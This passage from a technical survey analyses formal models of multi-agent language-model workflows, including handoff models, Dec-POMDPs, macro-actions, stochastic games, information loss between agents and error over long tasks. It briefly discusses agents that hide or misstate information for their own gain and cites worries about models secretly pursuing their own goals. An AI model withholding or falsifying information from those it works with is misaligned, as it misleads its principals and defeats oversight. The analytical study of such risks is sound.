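where γ̄ is the highest expected discount over any agent's turn and L measures how strongly later value depends on the next artifact. In the version without a tester, with ε = 0.7 and γ̄ = 0.81, the first term alone gives a limit of 3.7 on a loss that can't exceed 1. The formula is thus useless as a forecast for this workflow. It may still help to rank interfaces, since in the paper's synthetic test the estimated gap and the value actually lost had a correlation of about 0.92 as the agents saw less and less of the artifact.

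The paper's conclusion that the artifact and the active agent are enough at handoffs doesn't follow in general from its assumption that the latent state, the artifact, the private states and the active agent together form a Markov process. Suppose the planner has left out the clock, the coder has used UTC, and the tester draws new sample bookings for every test. With the earlier 60% detection rate, a new page fails its first test with a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. A page that has already passed once fails the next test with a probability of only about 9%, because passing made it more likely that UTC was right. If the artifact contains the program but no test results, the two pages look identical, and no single transition probability is correct for both. The company can fix this by keeping every test result in the artifact.

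### Whether it is an alternative to the Dec-POMDP

*Learning to Hand Off* calls the IC-SMDP "an alternative to (rather than special case of) Dec-POMDPs", on the grounds that a Dec-POMDP allows agents to act at the same time. As a claim about what the models can represent, this is wrong. A Dec-POMDP can represent the same workflow as follows:

1. The state contains the latent state, the artifact, every private state and the name of the active agent.
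2. Every agent gets an extra action, "wait", and the transition function ignores all actions except the active agent's.
3. The active agent observes φᵢ(*m*, ℓᵢ), and the others observe a blank.
4. The team's reward stays as it was.

Terry and colleagues prove the general version for their own turn-taking model, where each agent has its own reward. Once the state records whose turn it is, every such game has an equivalent game with simultaneous moves. If all the rewards are equal, that simultaneous game is a Dec-POMDP. They also prove that every simultaneous game has an equivalent turn-taking game, where agents commit to their actions one at a time without seeing each other's choices and the environment then reveals all the actions together.

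The paper's stated reason is that a translation would not preserve "the handoff structure", and some things do change. The run again has 60 steps instead of three turns. An idle tester that observes a blank at every step can also count the blanks and infer that the coder is struggling, which it couldn't do in the handoff model, so the modeller has to limit the tester's policies to prevent this. The IC-SMDP also forbids anyone from collecting the joint record of all agents for training, but this rule concerns access to data and could be added to a Dec-POMDP. Terry and colleagues argue more modestly for turn-taking models. They accept that the two kinds of model are equally powerful, but find "wait" actions inelegant and think that modelling one action at a time prevents bugs.

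### Agents whose work overlaps

Strict turns are a poor fit for many newer systems, where a main agent may start several subagents and keep working until their results come in. While the coder writes the page, a second coder might tidy up the company's date functions, and the tester's report on the old functions might arrive after they have changed. An IC-SMDP allows only one active agent at a time, so it cannot represent another agent changing the program during the coder's turn.

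*Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Konidaris and colleagues, 2019) presents a model for overlapping work of this kind. The model keeps the underlying Dec-POMDP but lets each agent choose among macro-actions, which can last many steps. A macro-action consists of a condition for starting it, a policy for the steps within it, and a probability of ending after each step. For example, the second coder's macro-action "tidy up the date functions" could start once the planner has approved it and end when the existing tests pass. An agent chooses again only when its own macro-action ends, and it bases that choice on a macro-observation, such as a summary of what happened.

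To evaluate a pair of such agents, Amato and colleagues expand the macro-actions into single steps. If the coder finishes in a given step with probability 0.2 and the tester, independently, with probability 0.5, then both finish with probability 0.1, only the coder with 0.1, only the tester with 0.4, and neither with 0.4. Any agent that has finished picks a new macro-action, and any that hasn't carries on. The calculation repeats until the horizon. *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes using Belief Space Macro-actions* (2015) instead models the completion times explicitly. It was written for teams of robots, some of which would otherwise stand idle until the others had finished.

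Macro-actions make the search for a good joint policy much smaller, but they can exclude the best one. If "write the page" can't be interrupted, a correction from the planner has to wait until the page is done. Amato and colleagues note that including all the single-step actions among the macro-actions restores the guarantee of finding the best policy, but makes planning at least as hard as in the original Dec-POMDP.

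Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, used this model for small language models that play cooperative games. At each decision, the model picks from a short menu, such as "clean the dirt at (4, 5)", and ordinary code works out the individual moves. Each agent on its own then faces a semi-Markov process, but the team doesn't, because its members' actions start and end at different times. This is why the IC-SMDP needs strict turns. Mao and Perrault also found that a team could earn a high reward in a cooking game while one agent did all the work and its partner stood idle. This can be detected from a record of each agent's macro-actions, but not from the shared reward.

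*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models cope when results arrive while they are doing other work. In its 200 tasks, a main agent receives subagent results that may be late, outdated, duplicated or in conflict, or learns that a subagent has failed. All nine agents tested succeeded less often when results arrived one by one than when they arrived together at the end (26.0% against 29.7% on average). Their separate scores for handling the critical result ranged from 19.2 to 45.1 out of 100. Agents did worst with repeated reports, such as a second copy of a completion message, which should change nothing.

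Zeng and colleagues deliberately timed the results to arrive at awkward moments, so the drop of 3.7 points does not estimate how much overlapping work hurts performance in practice. But the agreement across nine agents suggests that the difficulty is real. A simple instruction to rebuild the plan after every result, given to three of the agents, raised the handling score by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5–10.2% more model calls. Such a small gain is plausible if the right response to many of the results is to leave finished work alone.

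### Planners that set sub-goals

In another common arrangement, a planner gives an executor one sub-goal at a time. In *Multi²* by Park and Kwon (2026), the planner reads the task description *K* and the current observation *o* and writes a sub-goal *g*. The executor sees the observation and the sub-goal and takes actions *a* until the sub-goal is achieved or terminated, and then the planner writes the next one. The planner's policy is π(*g* | *o*; *K*) and the executor's is π(*a* | *o*; *g*).

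The executor's policy doesn't include *K*, so the executor learns what the sub-goal leaves out, such as the customer's time zone, only if the environment happens to show it. Park and Kwon focus on other failures, namely the gradual loss of the original goal over a long interaction, which they call objective drift, and the buildup of small execution errors. They keep the goal with the planner and train the executor to recover from errors.

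They model the planner and the executor as separate POMDPs, which lets them train the two agents in different ways. But each agent is then part of the other's environment, so changing the planner's prompt changes the executor's POMDP. Describing both agents in one IC-SMDP, with the sub-goal as the artifact, would make this dependence explicit.

### Agents with different owners

The models so far assume that the agents want the same result. If the agents belong to different companies, each may have its own reward, and the standard model is then a partially observable stochastic game, which replaces the team's reward R with a separate Rᵢ for each agent. *SOM* (2026) defines such a game for language-model agents and includes each agent's past rewards in its local history. An agent can then learn what its own actions earn but has to infer what the others want. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based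 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies these systems as cooperative, competitive or mixed-motive, according to how far the agents' goals agree.

Suppose the tester is working again and a contractor runs the planner. Each correct page is worth 1, of which the contractor receives 30%, and writing the clock into the task description costs the contractor 0.05 per request. If the planner always writes the clock, every page is correct and the contractor earns 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If it never does, 88% of the pages are correct and the contractor earns 0.264. The contractor therefore prefers to leave the clock out, although this lowers the two companies' combined earnings from 0.95 to 0.88. The contractor would need a share of about 42% before it gained more from always writing the clock than from never writing it. Under the earlier convention, the planner writes the clock only when it is local time.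 The contractor then pays 0.015 per request on average and earns 0.285, which is more than it earns by leaving the clock out, so the convention removes the conflict without changing the contractor's share.

In a game, each agent maximises its own reward rather than a shared total, so the analyst looks for a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. There may be several such sets, some of them bad for every agent. The analyst also can't assume that messages are truthful or complete, because an agent may gain from hiding or misstating what it knows.

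*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economics of delegation to multi-agent systems. A principal assigns work to an agent that knows more and may want something else, and the difference between the intended and the actual result is the agency loss. Rauba and colleagues are especially worried about language models that secretly pursue their own goals, but the failure in the contractor example doesn't require this. The original planner wants the same result as the company and writes nothing false, yet its omission still leads to wrong pages. This is a counterexample to the paper's claim that agents with fully aligned incentives report truthfully and that unequal information is therefore unproblematic.

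### Comparing the models

| Model | Who acts | What an agent sees | What passes between agents | Failures it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-POMDP | every agent at every step, if only by waiting | its own observations | messages and changes to shared files | missing information, conflicting conventions |
| IC-SMDP | one agent, which chooses its successor | its view of the artifact, and its private notes | the artifact | a wrong successor, endless handoffs, missing text (the gap counts only text cut from the reader's view) |
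| Macro-action Dec-POMDP | all agents, each on its own schedule | its own history, with a new macro-observation when a long action ends | messages and changes made during long actions | outdated results, idle agents, late corrections |
| Planner and executor | the planner between sub-goals, the executor during them | planner: task and observation; executor: observation and sub-goal | the sub-goal, then control | incomplete sub-goals, objective drift, accumulated execution errors |
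| Partially observable stochastic game | every agent, for its own reward | its own observations and often its own rewards | messages that may serve the sender | withheld or false information, effort saved at others' expense |

Some workflows need features from several rows. If the contractor's planner keeps revising the task description while the company's coder is working, the model must include both long actions and separate rewards. The handoff model is enough for the company's own three agents, which take strict turns and share a goal.

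## Information lost between agents

Agents that take strict turns and share a goal can still build the wrong page, because the coder can act only on the information that reaches it. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) studied how much a team can lose this way in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. The paper has two very different versions. The March 2026 version models a workflow as a fixed network of messages and measures the information lost in them. In the October 2026 revision, the agents can go back to the original records.

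### The delegated decision network

The March model is much simpler than a Dec-POMDP. The world doesn't change while the agents work, and only one final decision counts. The model has these parts:

- The target, *Y*, determines which final action is right. In the booking workflow, it is the clock that the page has to use.
- The common signal, *S*, reaches every agent, like the company's coding rules.
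- Each private signal, *X*ᵢ, reaches only one agent. The planner's private signal is the employee's request.
- Each message depends on the common signal, the sender's private signal and the messages that the sender has received. Messages never travel in a circle.
- The terminal decision is the action that the last agent chooses. It carries a loss, such as 1 for a wrong page and 0 for a correct one.

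The signals are exogenous, meaning they come from outside the agents, as test results and database records do. This excludes messages, which agents produce from information they already have.

Ao and colleagues prove that without new exogenous signals, no network can have a lower expected loss than one ideal decision maker who has all the signals. The argument takes four steps:

1. Let *H* be the common signal and all the private signals together. (*H* stands for information in this section, not for the horizon.)
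2. Take any network and any rules for its agents. Given *H*, every message follows from these rules, and so does the final action. The only other influence is chance, such as the random choice of a language model's words, which reveals nothing about *Y*.
3. The ideal decision maker can therefore imitate the network. It reads *H*, draws the planner's message with the probabilities that the planner would have used, does the same for every later agent, and ends with each action exactly as often as the network does. Its expected loss then equals the network's.
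4. Imitation is only one of the rules open to the ideal decision maker, so its best rule is at least as good.

The Bayes risk is the lowest expected loss that any rule can reach with given information. By the theorem, no network that works from *H* can have an expected loss below the Bayes risk with *H*. The same argument applies to part of a workflow. Suppose the planner never writes the required clock into the task description, and the coder therefore gets 30 pages in 100 wrong. A reviewer that reads only the page and the same description can't lower that number, however well it reasons. The tester lowers it to 12 because it has a new signal, the correct dates from the employee's department.

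The theorem assumes an ideal decision maker that reads everything effortlessly and never miscalculates. No actual language model does either, so the theorem doesn't predict that one model with all the files will beat a team. It does imply that when a team wins, either a new signal came in or the team made better use of the signals that were already there.

### Measuring the loss

The March version measures what a message loses by scoring probabilities instead of actions. Under log loss, an agent states a probability for each possible value of *Y*, and its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the true value. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.693 nats. The lowest possible expected loss with information *Z* is the conditional entropy, Ent(*Y* | *Z*), which measures the uncertainty about *Y* that remains after reading *Z*.

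Let *M* be everything that the last agent sees. The loss from communication is then

Ent(*Y* | *M*) − Ent(*Y* | *H*) = I(*Y*; *H* | *M*)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much someone who has already read *M* could still learn about *Y* from *H*. It is zero if *M* gives the same probabilities for *Y* as *H* does. A message can therefore leave out almost everything, including the employee's name and exact words, without any loss for this decision.

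In the booking example, the request settles which clock is right, so Ent(*Y* | *H*) is zero. It stays at zero for the coder if the planner always writes the field. If the planner never does, the coder knows only that 70% of requests need UTC, and the loss at its decision is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611 nats

The tester then recovers part of the lost information. If the coder uses UTC and the page fails, the right clock must be local time. If the page passes, there is still a probability of about 15% that local time is right. Averaged over both outcomes, 0.341 nats of uncertainty remain, so the test provides 0.270 nats of information.

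Under the earlier convention, where the planner writes the field only for local time, the loss is zero as well.

The same amount of information, measured in nats, can prevent different numbers of wrong pages. For example, a vague hint in the task description might lower the coder's probability for local time from 0.30 to 0.15 in half of all cases and raise it to 0.45 in the other half. The hint provides 0.055 nats, but the coder would still choose UTC every time, so the number of wrong pages wouldn't change.

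When each agent works only from the message before it, the losses add up along the chain:

I(*Y*; *H* | *M*ₖ) = I(*Y*; *H* | *M*₁) + I(*Y*; *M*₁ | *M*₂) + … + I(*Y*; *M*ₖ₋₁ | *M*ₖ)

Each term is the rise in uncertainty at one handoff, and the intermediate entropies cancel in the sum. Suppose the planner always writes the field, but two summarising agents stand between it and the coder, and each drops the field from one in five of the descriptions that still have it. The first summary loses 0.122 nats and the second another 0.098, for a total of 0.220. No term can be negative, so lengthening the chain cannot recover information lost earlier. If the coder can open the employee's request, however, it no longer depends on the chain, and the loss can fall to zero. Letting the tester read the request helps in the same way. It adds no information to the team as a whole, but gives a second agent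 direct access to the request.

### Missing information and poor use of it

The theorem describes the best possible reader of a message. A real agent can go wrong because the message lacks something or because it uses the message badly, and the October revision separates these two causes. It writes the probability of a wrong final decision as

V(*H*) + e(*H*)

where *H* is now whatever the deciding agent has at that stage, including the reports it has received. V(*H*) is the minimum risk, the probability of error that remains if the agent always picks the action most likely to be right given *H*. The excess risk, e(*H*), is the additional error from using *H* badly, and it can't be negative.

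In one version of the booking workflow, the planner never writes the field and the coder uses UTC. The coder's minimum risk is 0.3 and its excess risk is zero, because no coder could do better with that description. In another version, the planner writes the field only for local time, but the coder reads a missing field as local time too. The description contains all that the coder needs, so the minimum risk is zero and the whole error of 0.7 before testing is excess. Explaining the convention in the coder's prompt would fix the second workflow but not the first.

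Ao and colleagues used this split to examine what a reviewer adds. In eight scheduling problems, a planner proposed an assignment based on short reports from other agents, and five of the eight proposals were correct. A reviewer who saw the proposal and the same reports also got five right. A reviewer who could open the underlying records got all eight right, using an average of 2.25 extra records per problem. They also calculated the minimum risk achievable from the reports, which averaged 0.454. Both the planner and the first reviewer reached that minimum in every case. Eight cases are very few, but the calculation is exact, so better reasoning from the same reports could not have lowered the risk in any of them.

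The revision also changes the subject of the paper. In the March version, the messages were final, and the main result was a lower bound on the team's error. In the October version, a coordinator can keep opening records, using resources each time, until it is certain either that a plan is correct or that no correct plan exists. A good report then reduces later reading as well as supporting an immediate decision.

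The best report for an agent to send depends on what the other agents report. Suppose a coordinator needs a time slot when two providers are both free, out of 100 slots numbered 00 to 99. Each provider is free in exactly one slot and may send a single digit. If both send the first digit and the digits match, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten further checks. If one sends the first digit and the other sends the last, the reports are just as long and accurate, but only one slot can suit both, and two checks are always enough.

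The same holds for agents with identical jobs. A service centre has room for eleven of its twelve appointments, so it must find an outside provider for one of them. For each appointment, a specialist reads a record that lists an available provider with probability 0.6. The specialist may answer one yes-or-no question, either "Is any provider available?" or "Is this particular provider available?" The particular provider is available with probability 0.1. A yes to the particular question solves the problem, while after a yes to the general question the coordinator must still open that record to find the provider. By the revision's formula, the coordinator opens 1.00 further records on average if all twelve specialists answer the general question and 0.51 if all answer the particular one. The best plan has two specialists answer the general question and ten the particular one, which lowers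 the average to 0.39.

In a test of 24 small cases with language models in all the roles, a calculated mix of this kind needed 1.00 extra reads on average, compared with 1.46 and 1.58 for the two designs in which all specialists answered the same question. Every final decision was correct under all three designs, so the benefit was fewer extra reads, and it depended on knowing how often providers are available.

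The revision also warns against judging reports by how often they allow an immediate answer. For example, ten machines might each be free or busy, while a spare machine is in one of 1,024 places. A report of ten yes-or-no facts can give either the status of the ten machines or the location of the spare. If most requests concern one of the ten, reporting their status allows immediate answers most often. But a request for the spare may then take 1,023 checks, whereas reporting the spare's location means no request takes more than one. This gap shrinks if the coordinator can easily read the complete record.

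### One agent with the same budget

The theorem about the ideal decision maker is a form of the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It states that nobody can learn more about *Y* from a processed version of some data than from the data. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to a comparison between one agent and several. If *C* is the full context of a single agent and the messages *M* in a team depend only on *C*, then

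I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

and the lowest possible error from *C* is no higher than from *M*.

This argument applies only if the single agent makes perfect use of its context, which language models often don't when the context is long or full of irrelevant text. Tran and Kiela model this imperfection as a damaged context, C̃. The inequality doesn't determine whether C̃ or *M* is more informative, so a team might do better.

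The experiment compared the designs on questions that require several facts in sequence. The single agent had the same cap on reasoning tokens as each team had in total. In the sequential team, which is closest to a single agent, a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them in order, and a final agent combines the results. In the debate team, two agents answer and then criticise each other. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

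| Cap on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 |

The single agent beat the sequential team by about four points at all but the lowest token caps. Its lead over the debate team almost disappeared at 10,000 tokens, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro the debate team scored higher on the harder set. The paper's title is therefore too strong. The paper's more careful finding is that a single agent usually does at least as well when both designs have the same token cap. That fits the results except at the 100-token cap, where Tran and Kiela note that neither design produced useful reasoning.

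The token budget was a cap, and the designs used different amounts of it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000 tokens, the sequential team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent, although Tran and Kiela describe their Gemini count as approximate. In this comparison, the single agent was right and the team wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse was true on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

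Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context. With 30% of the words replaced at random, the single agent still did better than the sequential team, but with 70% replaced, the team did better. Masking words gave a similar pattern. When they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences, however, the single agent kept at least a small lead at the heaviest level of damage. These results support the idea that a team can help a model that struggles with its input, but they fit the theory poorly. Both designs appear to have received the damaged text. If so, the inequality applies with the damaged text in place of *C*, and an ideal single reader of that text would do at least as well as any team. The team's advantage must then come from lower excess risk, since it had no better information.

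In all these questions, every agent has access to the same material. In the booking workflow, only the planner has the request, so the company can't use this experiment to choose between one agent and three. It would first have to give the single agent everything that its three agents now receive separately.

### What a message contains and what the receiver can use

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) starts with a case in which relaying probabilities fails completely. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the probability of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. Exchanging these probabilities therefore reveals nothing and loses ln 2 (0.693) nats of information, while exchanging the connector types would settle the question.

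A larger version of the task added capacity and temperature requirements. The predictions were correct in 44 of 60 cases when agents reported exact probabilities and in all 60 when they sent the facts. An agent that holds all the evidence can convey all the information needed for the answer through its probabilities, but when the evidence is spread over several agents, their separate probabilities may not be enough.

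The agents' reported probabilities are enough when their observations are independent of each other given *Y* and the shared evidence, but the receiver must count the shared evidence only once. Suppose a shared inspection puts the odds that a machine is faulty at 3 to 1. Three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors signal a fault. Each agent then reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds of about 38 to 1, or 97%. Averaging the reports gives 87.5%, which is too low.

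Chu and Shen also checked the formula for information loss against actual performance. For nine versions of a sensor task, they calculated how much information exact probability reports must lose, then measured the loss with Qwen3.5-27B. The two figures differed by at most 0.020 nats. This is unusually direct support for using the theory to predict losses, although the tasks were artificial and the agent team's final probabilities came from a fixed formula. A smaller model from the same family deviated much more from the predictions because it made errors in its probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

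Even when a message has room for what the receiver needs, the sender has to select it. In a lookup task, one agent had a table of error codes and another knew which code mattered. Their messages were limited to 64 tokens in total. Answers were correct in 74 of 100 cases when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit, and in all 100 when the second agent named the code first. This advantage disappeared when a program compressed the table to fit the limit. Asking also used more computation, about 12,200 tokens per case against 4,700, because it took three model calls instead of one. It works only if the agent names the code, which Gemma, a model from another family, failed to do in 32 of 50 exchanges. Gemma did slightly worse with questions than without them.

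An omission similar to the planner's occurred in the compatibility task. When the agents discussed the order in turn, Qwen3.5-27B made seven errors in 60 cases, and in all seven a relevant fact had never reached the reader. The message limit left the first speaker 21 tokens, and the scaffold's instructions were to send at most two facts, although the speaker had three relevant ones and all three would have fitted. The scaffold therefore encouraged the omission, so the model was not solely to blame, and the easiest repair is to change the scaffold.

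A reader can also make errors when the message it receives is complete. In one test, a compact table with 1,024 entries fit within a 256-token limit, but the reader answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when given identical prompts and a larger allowance for reasoning. The minimum risk was zero in both cases, so the three errors were excess risk.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, call a message Bayes-sufficient if it preserves everything in the sender's context that bears on the receiver's next action. They prove that a receiver that makes no errors with the full context can have an error close to one half when it gets a much shorter Bayes-sufficient message instead. The proof constructs a task and a receiver that can't decode the message. It shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur.

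Their experiments suggest that the form of a message matters in practice. Recoding messages without changing the correct action lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on one benchmark, 6.0 on another and 3.5 on a third, and made no difference on a fourth. The effect of short messages also varied with the task. With Qwen3.5-9B as the receiver and a larger model as the sender, messages of at most 128 tokens raised accuracy from 0.633 to 0.775 on a benchmark about finding relevant code. They lowered it from 0.889 to 0.653 on a tool-use benchmark, where the receiver could already see most of what it needed. Accuracy on the tool-use benchmark was higher, at 0.917, when Qwen3.5-9B wrote the messages itself than when the larger model wrote them.

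Xie and colleagues divide the total loss into three parts. In the booking workflow, externalisation loss occurs if the planner leaves local time out of the task description. Absorption loss occurs if the coder reads a description that mentions local time but leaves it out of its own plan. Action-closure loss occurs if the coder plans to use local time but calls the server's clock anyway. Only externalisation loss is information lost in the sense of Ao and colleagues. The other two occur after the message has arrived, and a better task description fixes them only if its wording makes the information easier for the coder to use.

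Xie and colleagues gave eight models the same stored messages to isolate the receiver's effect. DeepSeek-R1 identified the right file or other target in 73.2% of cases and chose both the right target and the right action in 73.1%. GLM-5 identified the right target in slightly more cases (74.1%) but got both right in only 38.2%. For MiniMax-M2.5, the figures were 61.3% and 3.6%. Since the messages were identical, these differences can't come from the sender.

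Some of this loss may come from the scoring. The typical error was to read a file when the expected next action was to edit it. Reading a file before changing it is often sensible, and a test of one step at a time can't show whether the agent would have made the right edit afterwards. The comparison between models is still valid, but a score of 3.6% doesn't mean that MiniMax-M2.5 would fail 96% of complete tasks.

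### Teams that talk until they agree

In the examples so far, messages travel along a planned route. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents instead talk for up to six rounds before making a joint decision. In one task, two agents design a menu, and each knows only some of the ingredients in stock and some of the guests' preferences. In another, a leader and two workers divide up jobs, and each knows its own resources but only part of the shared ones. The true situation doesn't change while the agents talk, so this is again a single decision with information divided among them.

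The study compares each team with a centralised baseline, a single agent that receives all the observations already merged. A program calculates the best possible decision from the true situation, which scores 100 points. A decision that breaks a constraint, such as a menu that needs unavailable ingredients, scores zero. The table shows average scores for four of the seven models, with a calculator and an optimisation program available to all agents.

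| Model | Menu from numbers: team / one agent | Menu from descriptions: team / one agent | Dividing up jobs: team / one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.3 / 98.4 | 54.6 / 90.8 | 76.1 / 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.7 / 98.1 | 83.9 / 92.3 | 80.6 / 89.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 / 99.3 | 24.2 / 87.9 | 68.0 / 44.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.3 / 98.5 | 33.9 / 77.2 | 60.0 / 36.2 |

In the numerical menu task, the agents' observations together contain the full situation, so a team that shared everything and calculated correctly would score 100. GPT-4.1-mini scored 99.3 when given the merged observations and 35.5 as a team. Since the model could solve the problem with all the information in one place, most of the loss occurred in the exchange between agents.

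The descriptions are in ordinary language and may leave out some of a guest's preferences, which the agents could not recover by talking to each other. Wang and colleagues therefore point out that even an oracle, an ideal reader of all the descriptions, may score below 100. The centralised results still give a minimum for the best score the descriptions allow. One DeepSeek-V3.2 agent with all the descriptions scored 92.3, so at least 8.4 of the 16.1 points that the DeepSeek-V3.2 team missed were attainable.

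In dividing up jobs, the two weaker models instead did better as a team than as a single agent. GPT-4.1-mini scored 68.0 as a team and 44.8 as a single agent with complete information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the floor applies to an ideal decision maker. The single agent had complete information and still fell far short of ideal, so all its missing points are excess risk. The team broke a constraint in 20% of cases and the single agent in 52%, so the team's advantage probably came from catching impossible plans. Wang and colleagues suggest that talking gives agents a chance to reflect and correct errors. But each round of talk also adds model calls, and the study had no single agent that could revise its plan equally often, so it can't show whether the second opinion helped or only the extra computation.

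## Error over long tasks and the choice to divide work

Most of the examples in the last section ended in a single decision. The booking run takes 60 steps, and an uncorrected mistake at any of them can spoil the page. The simplest description of such a task is the product model, which assumes that the task succeeds only if every step does and that steps fail independently. If each step fails with probability ε, a task of *L* steps succeeds with probability

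S = (1 − ε)^L

If each step fails 1% of the time, all 60 steps succeed in 55% of runs. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the share rises to 74%.

Sums are easier to handle than products, so researchers often give each step a log-loss, g = −ln(1 − ε). The log-losses of the steps add up to a total *G*, and the task succeeds with probability e^(−G). A 1% failure rate gives a log-loss of 0.01005 nats, so 60 such steps total 0.603 nats, and the probability of success is again e^(−0.603), or 55%. Nats here measure how often steps fail, rather than uncertainty about the right answer as in the last section.

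Both assumptions are strong. The coder in the booking run fixed a misspelt variable and a crash, so a "failed" step must mean a mistake that nobody fixes later. Steps also don't fail independently if some requests are harder than others. Suppose steps never fail on half of all requests and fail 2% of the time on the other half. The average failure rate per step is still 1%, but 65% of runs succeed instead of 55%, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs.

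### Context load against handoff loss

The product model alone gives no reason to divide a task, since three agents with 20 steps each have the same 60 chances to fail as one agent with 60 steps. Dividing can help if an agent makes more mistakes when it has more text to read. Anchan and Sen (2026) model this in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, an October preprint. In their model, a single agent keeps everything it has read and written in its context, and its failure rate rises with the length of that context, a relationship they call the context degradation curve. A new agent starts with a short context but must rely on a summary. The handoff tax is the log-loss that the summary adds compared with the full record, excluding the effect of length.

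Their illustration is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary has 300. A step with *c* tokens of context has a log-loss of

g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c

and each handoff adds 0.02. These parameters are illustrative. Anchan and Sen chose them to be plausible and did not measure them.

At step *t*, the single agent has 1,000 + 400*t* tokens in its context and a log-loss of 0.007 + 0.002*t*. A new agent that handles only this transaction reads 1,700 tokens. Its log-loss is 0.0105, or 0.0305 with the handoff. Using a new agent at step *t* therefore saves 0.002*t* − 0.0235, which is negative at first. The first step needs no handoff, so the total advantage of dividing the work is the sum from step 2 to step *L*:

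D(L) = 0.001(L − 1)(L + 2) − 0.0235(L − 1)

The net benefit of dividing the work turns positive at 22 transactions, the crossover depth. The ten handoffs before step 12 lose more than they save. Each handoff from step 12 onwards is a net gain, but these gains don't offset the earlier losses until step 22.

The crossover comes much earlier if each agent handles several transactions. The table gives the probability that every step succeeds.

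| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions | New agent for every transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| 22 | 52% | 68% | 52% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% | 22% |

With five transactions per agent, dividing wins from the eighth transaction on. The advice that one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions is therefore right only if the alternative is a new agent every time. In a long task, handing off every *m* steps costs *h*/*m* per step, where *h* is the handoff tax, and letting the context grow in between costs about λ*km*/2, where λ is the slope of the curve and *k* the number of tokens added per step. The sum is smallest at

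m = √(2h / λk) = √(0.04 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5

If the curve is flat, dividing a task never helps, however long it is. The theorem about the ideal decision maker corresponds to this case, because an ideal reader doesn't get worse with more text. If the curve rises and then levels off, dividing helps only when the handoff tax is smaller than the total a new agent saves over its turn. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, the handoff tax is 0.204 nats and a one-step agent can never save more than 0.163, so one-step turns are always worse than not dividing. With two-step turns, the same tax covers twice as many steps, and dividing helps at every depth from 28 on.

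The model is based on the number of contexts rather than the number of agents, so a single agent that writes itself a summary and clears its memory incurs the same overhead and gets the same benefit as a team.

The same calculation applies to the booking company. Suppose its run also adds 400 tokens per step and each handoff note has 300. Summed over all 60 steps, a single agent then reads about 395,000 more tokens than a planner with 10 steps, a coder with 35 and a tester with 15. A planner that never records the required clock lowers success from 1.00 to 0.88, a handoff loss of −ln 0.88 = 0.128 nats. If the other handoff loses nothing, dividing the work improves the chance of success when each token of context adds more than 0.128/395,000 nats to the loss per step. That is about a third of a percentage point of failure per step for every 10,000 tokens. The slope in the ledger illustration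 is 15 times as steep. If the planner always records the clock, dividing the work helps whenever the loss per step rises with context length.

### The test on ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model. Each ledger had a running balance and six kinds of transaction. Two of these kinds refer to an earlier transaction only by its number, so the agent has to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. The single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the divided system, a new agent took over every five transactions with a handoff note of up to about 300 tokens.

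The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens of context to 71% above 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen let an agent process twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Steps failed less often from the note (2.0% against 5.2%), but the note was much shorter than the conversation. After correcting for length, they estimated a tax of 0.036 nats per handoff, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with no tax and with one five times the estimate.

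They used these measurements to calculate a crossover at depth 10 and to predict how often each system would get a ledger right. They ran 100 ledgers at each of three depths.

| Transactions | One agent: predicted / observed | Divided: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% / 50% | 61% / 69% |
| 50 | 1% / 6% | 27% / 24% |
| 100 | 0% / 0% | 7% / 11% |

The divided system did better at every depth, and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. This is better support than most workflow models have, but it covers only one language model and one task, and no run tested the crossover. The interval for the crossover is 6 to 27 transactions, so even the runs at 20 may not be clearly past it.

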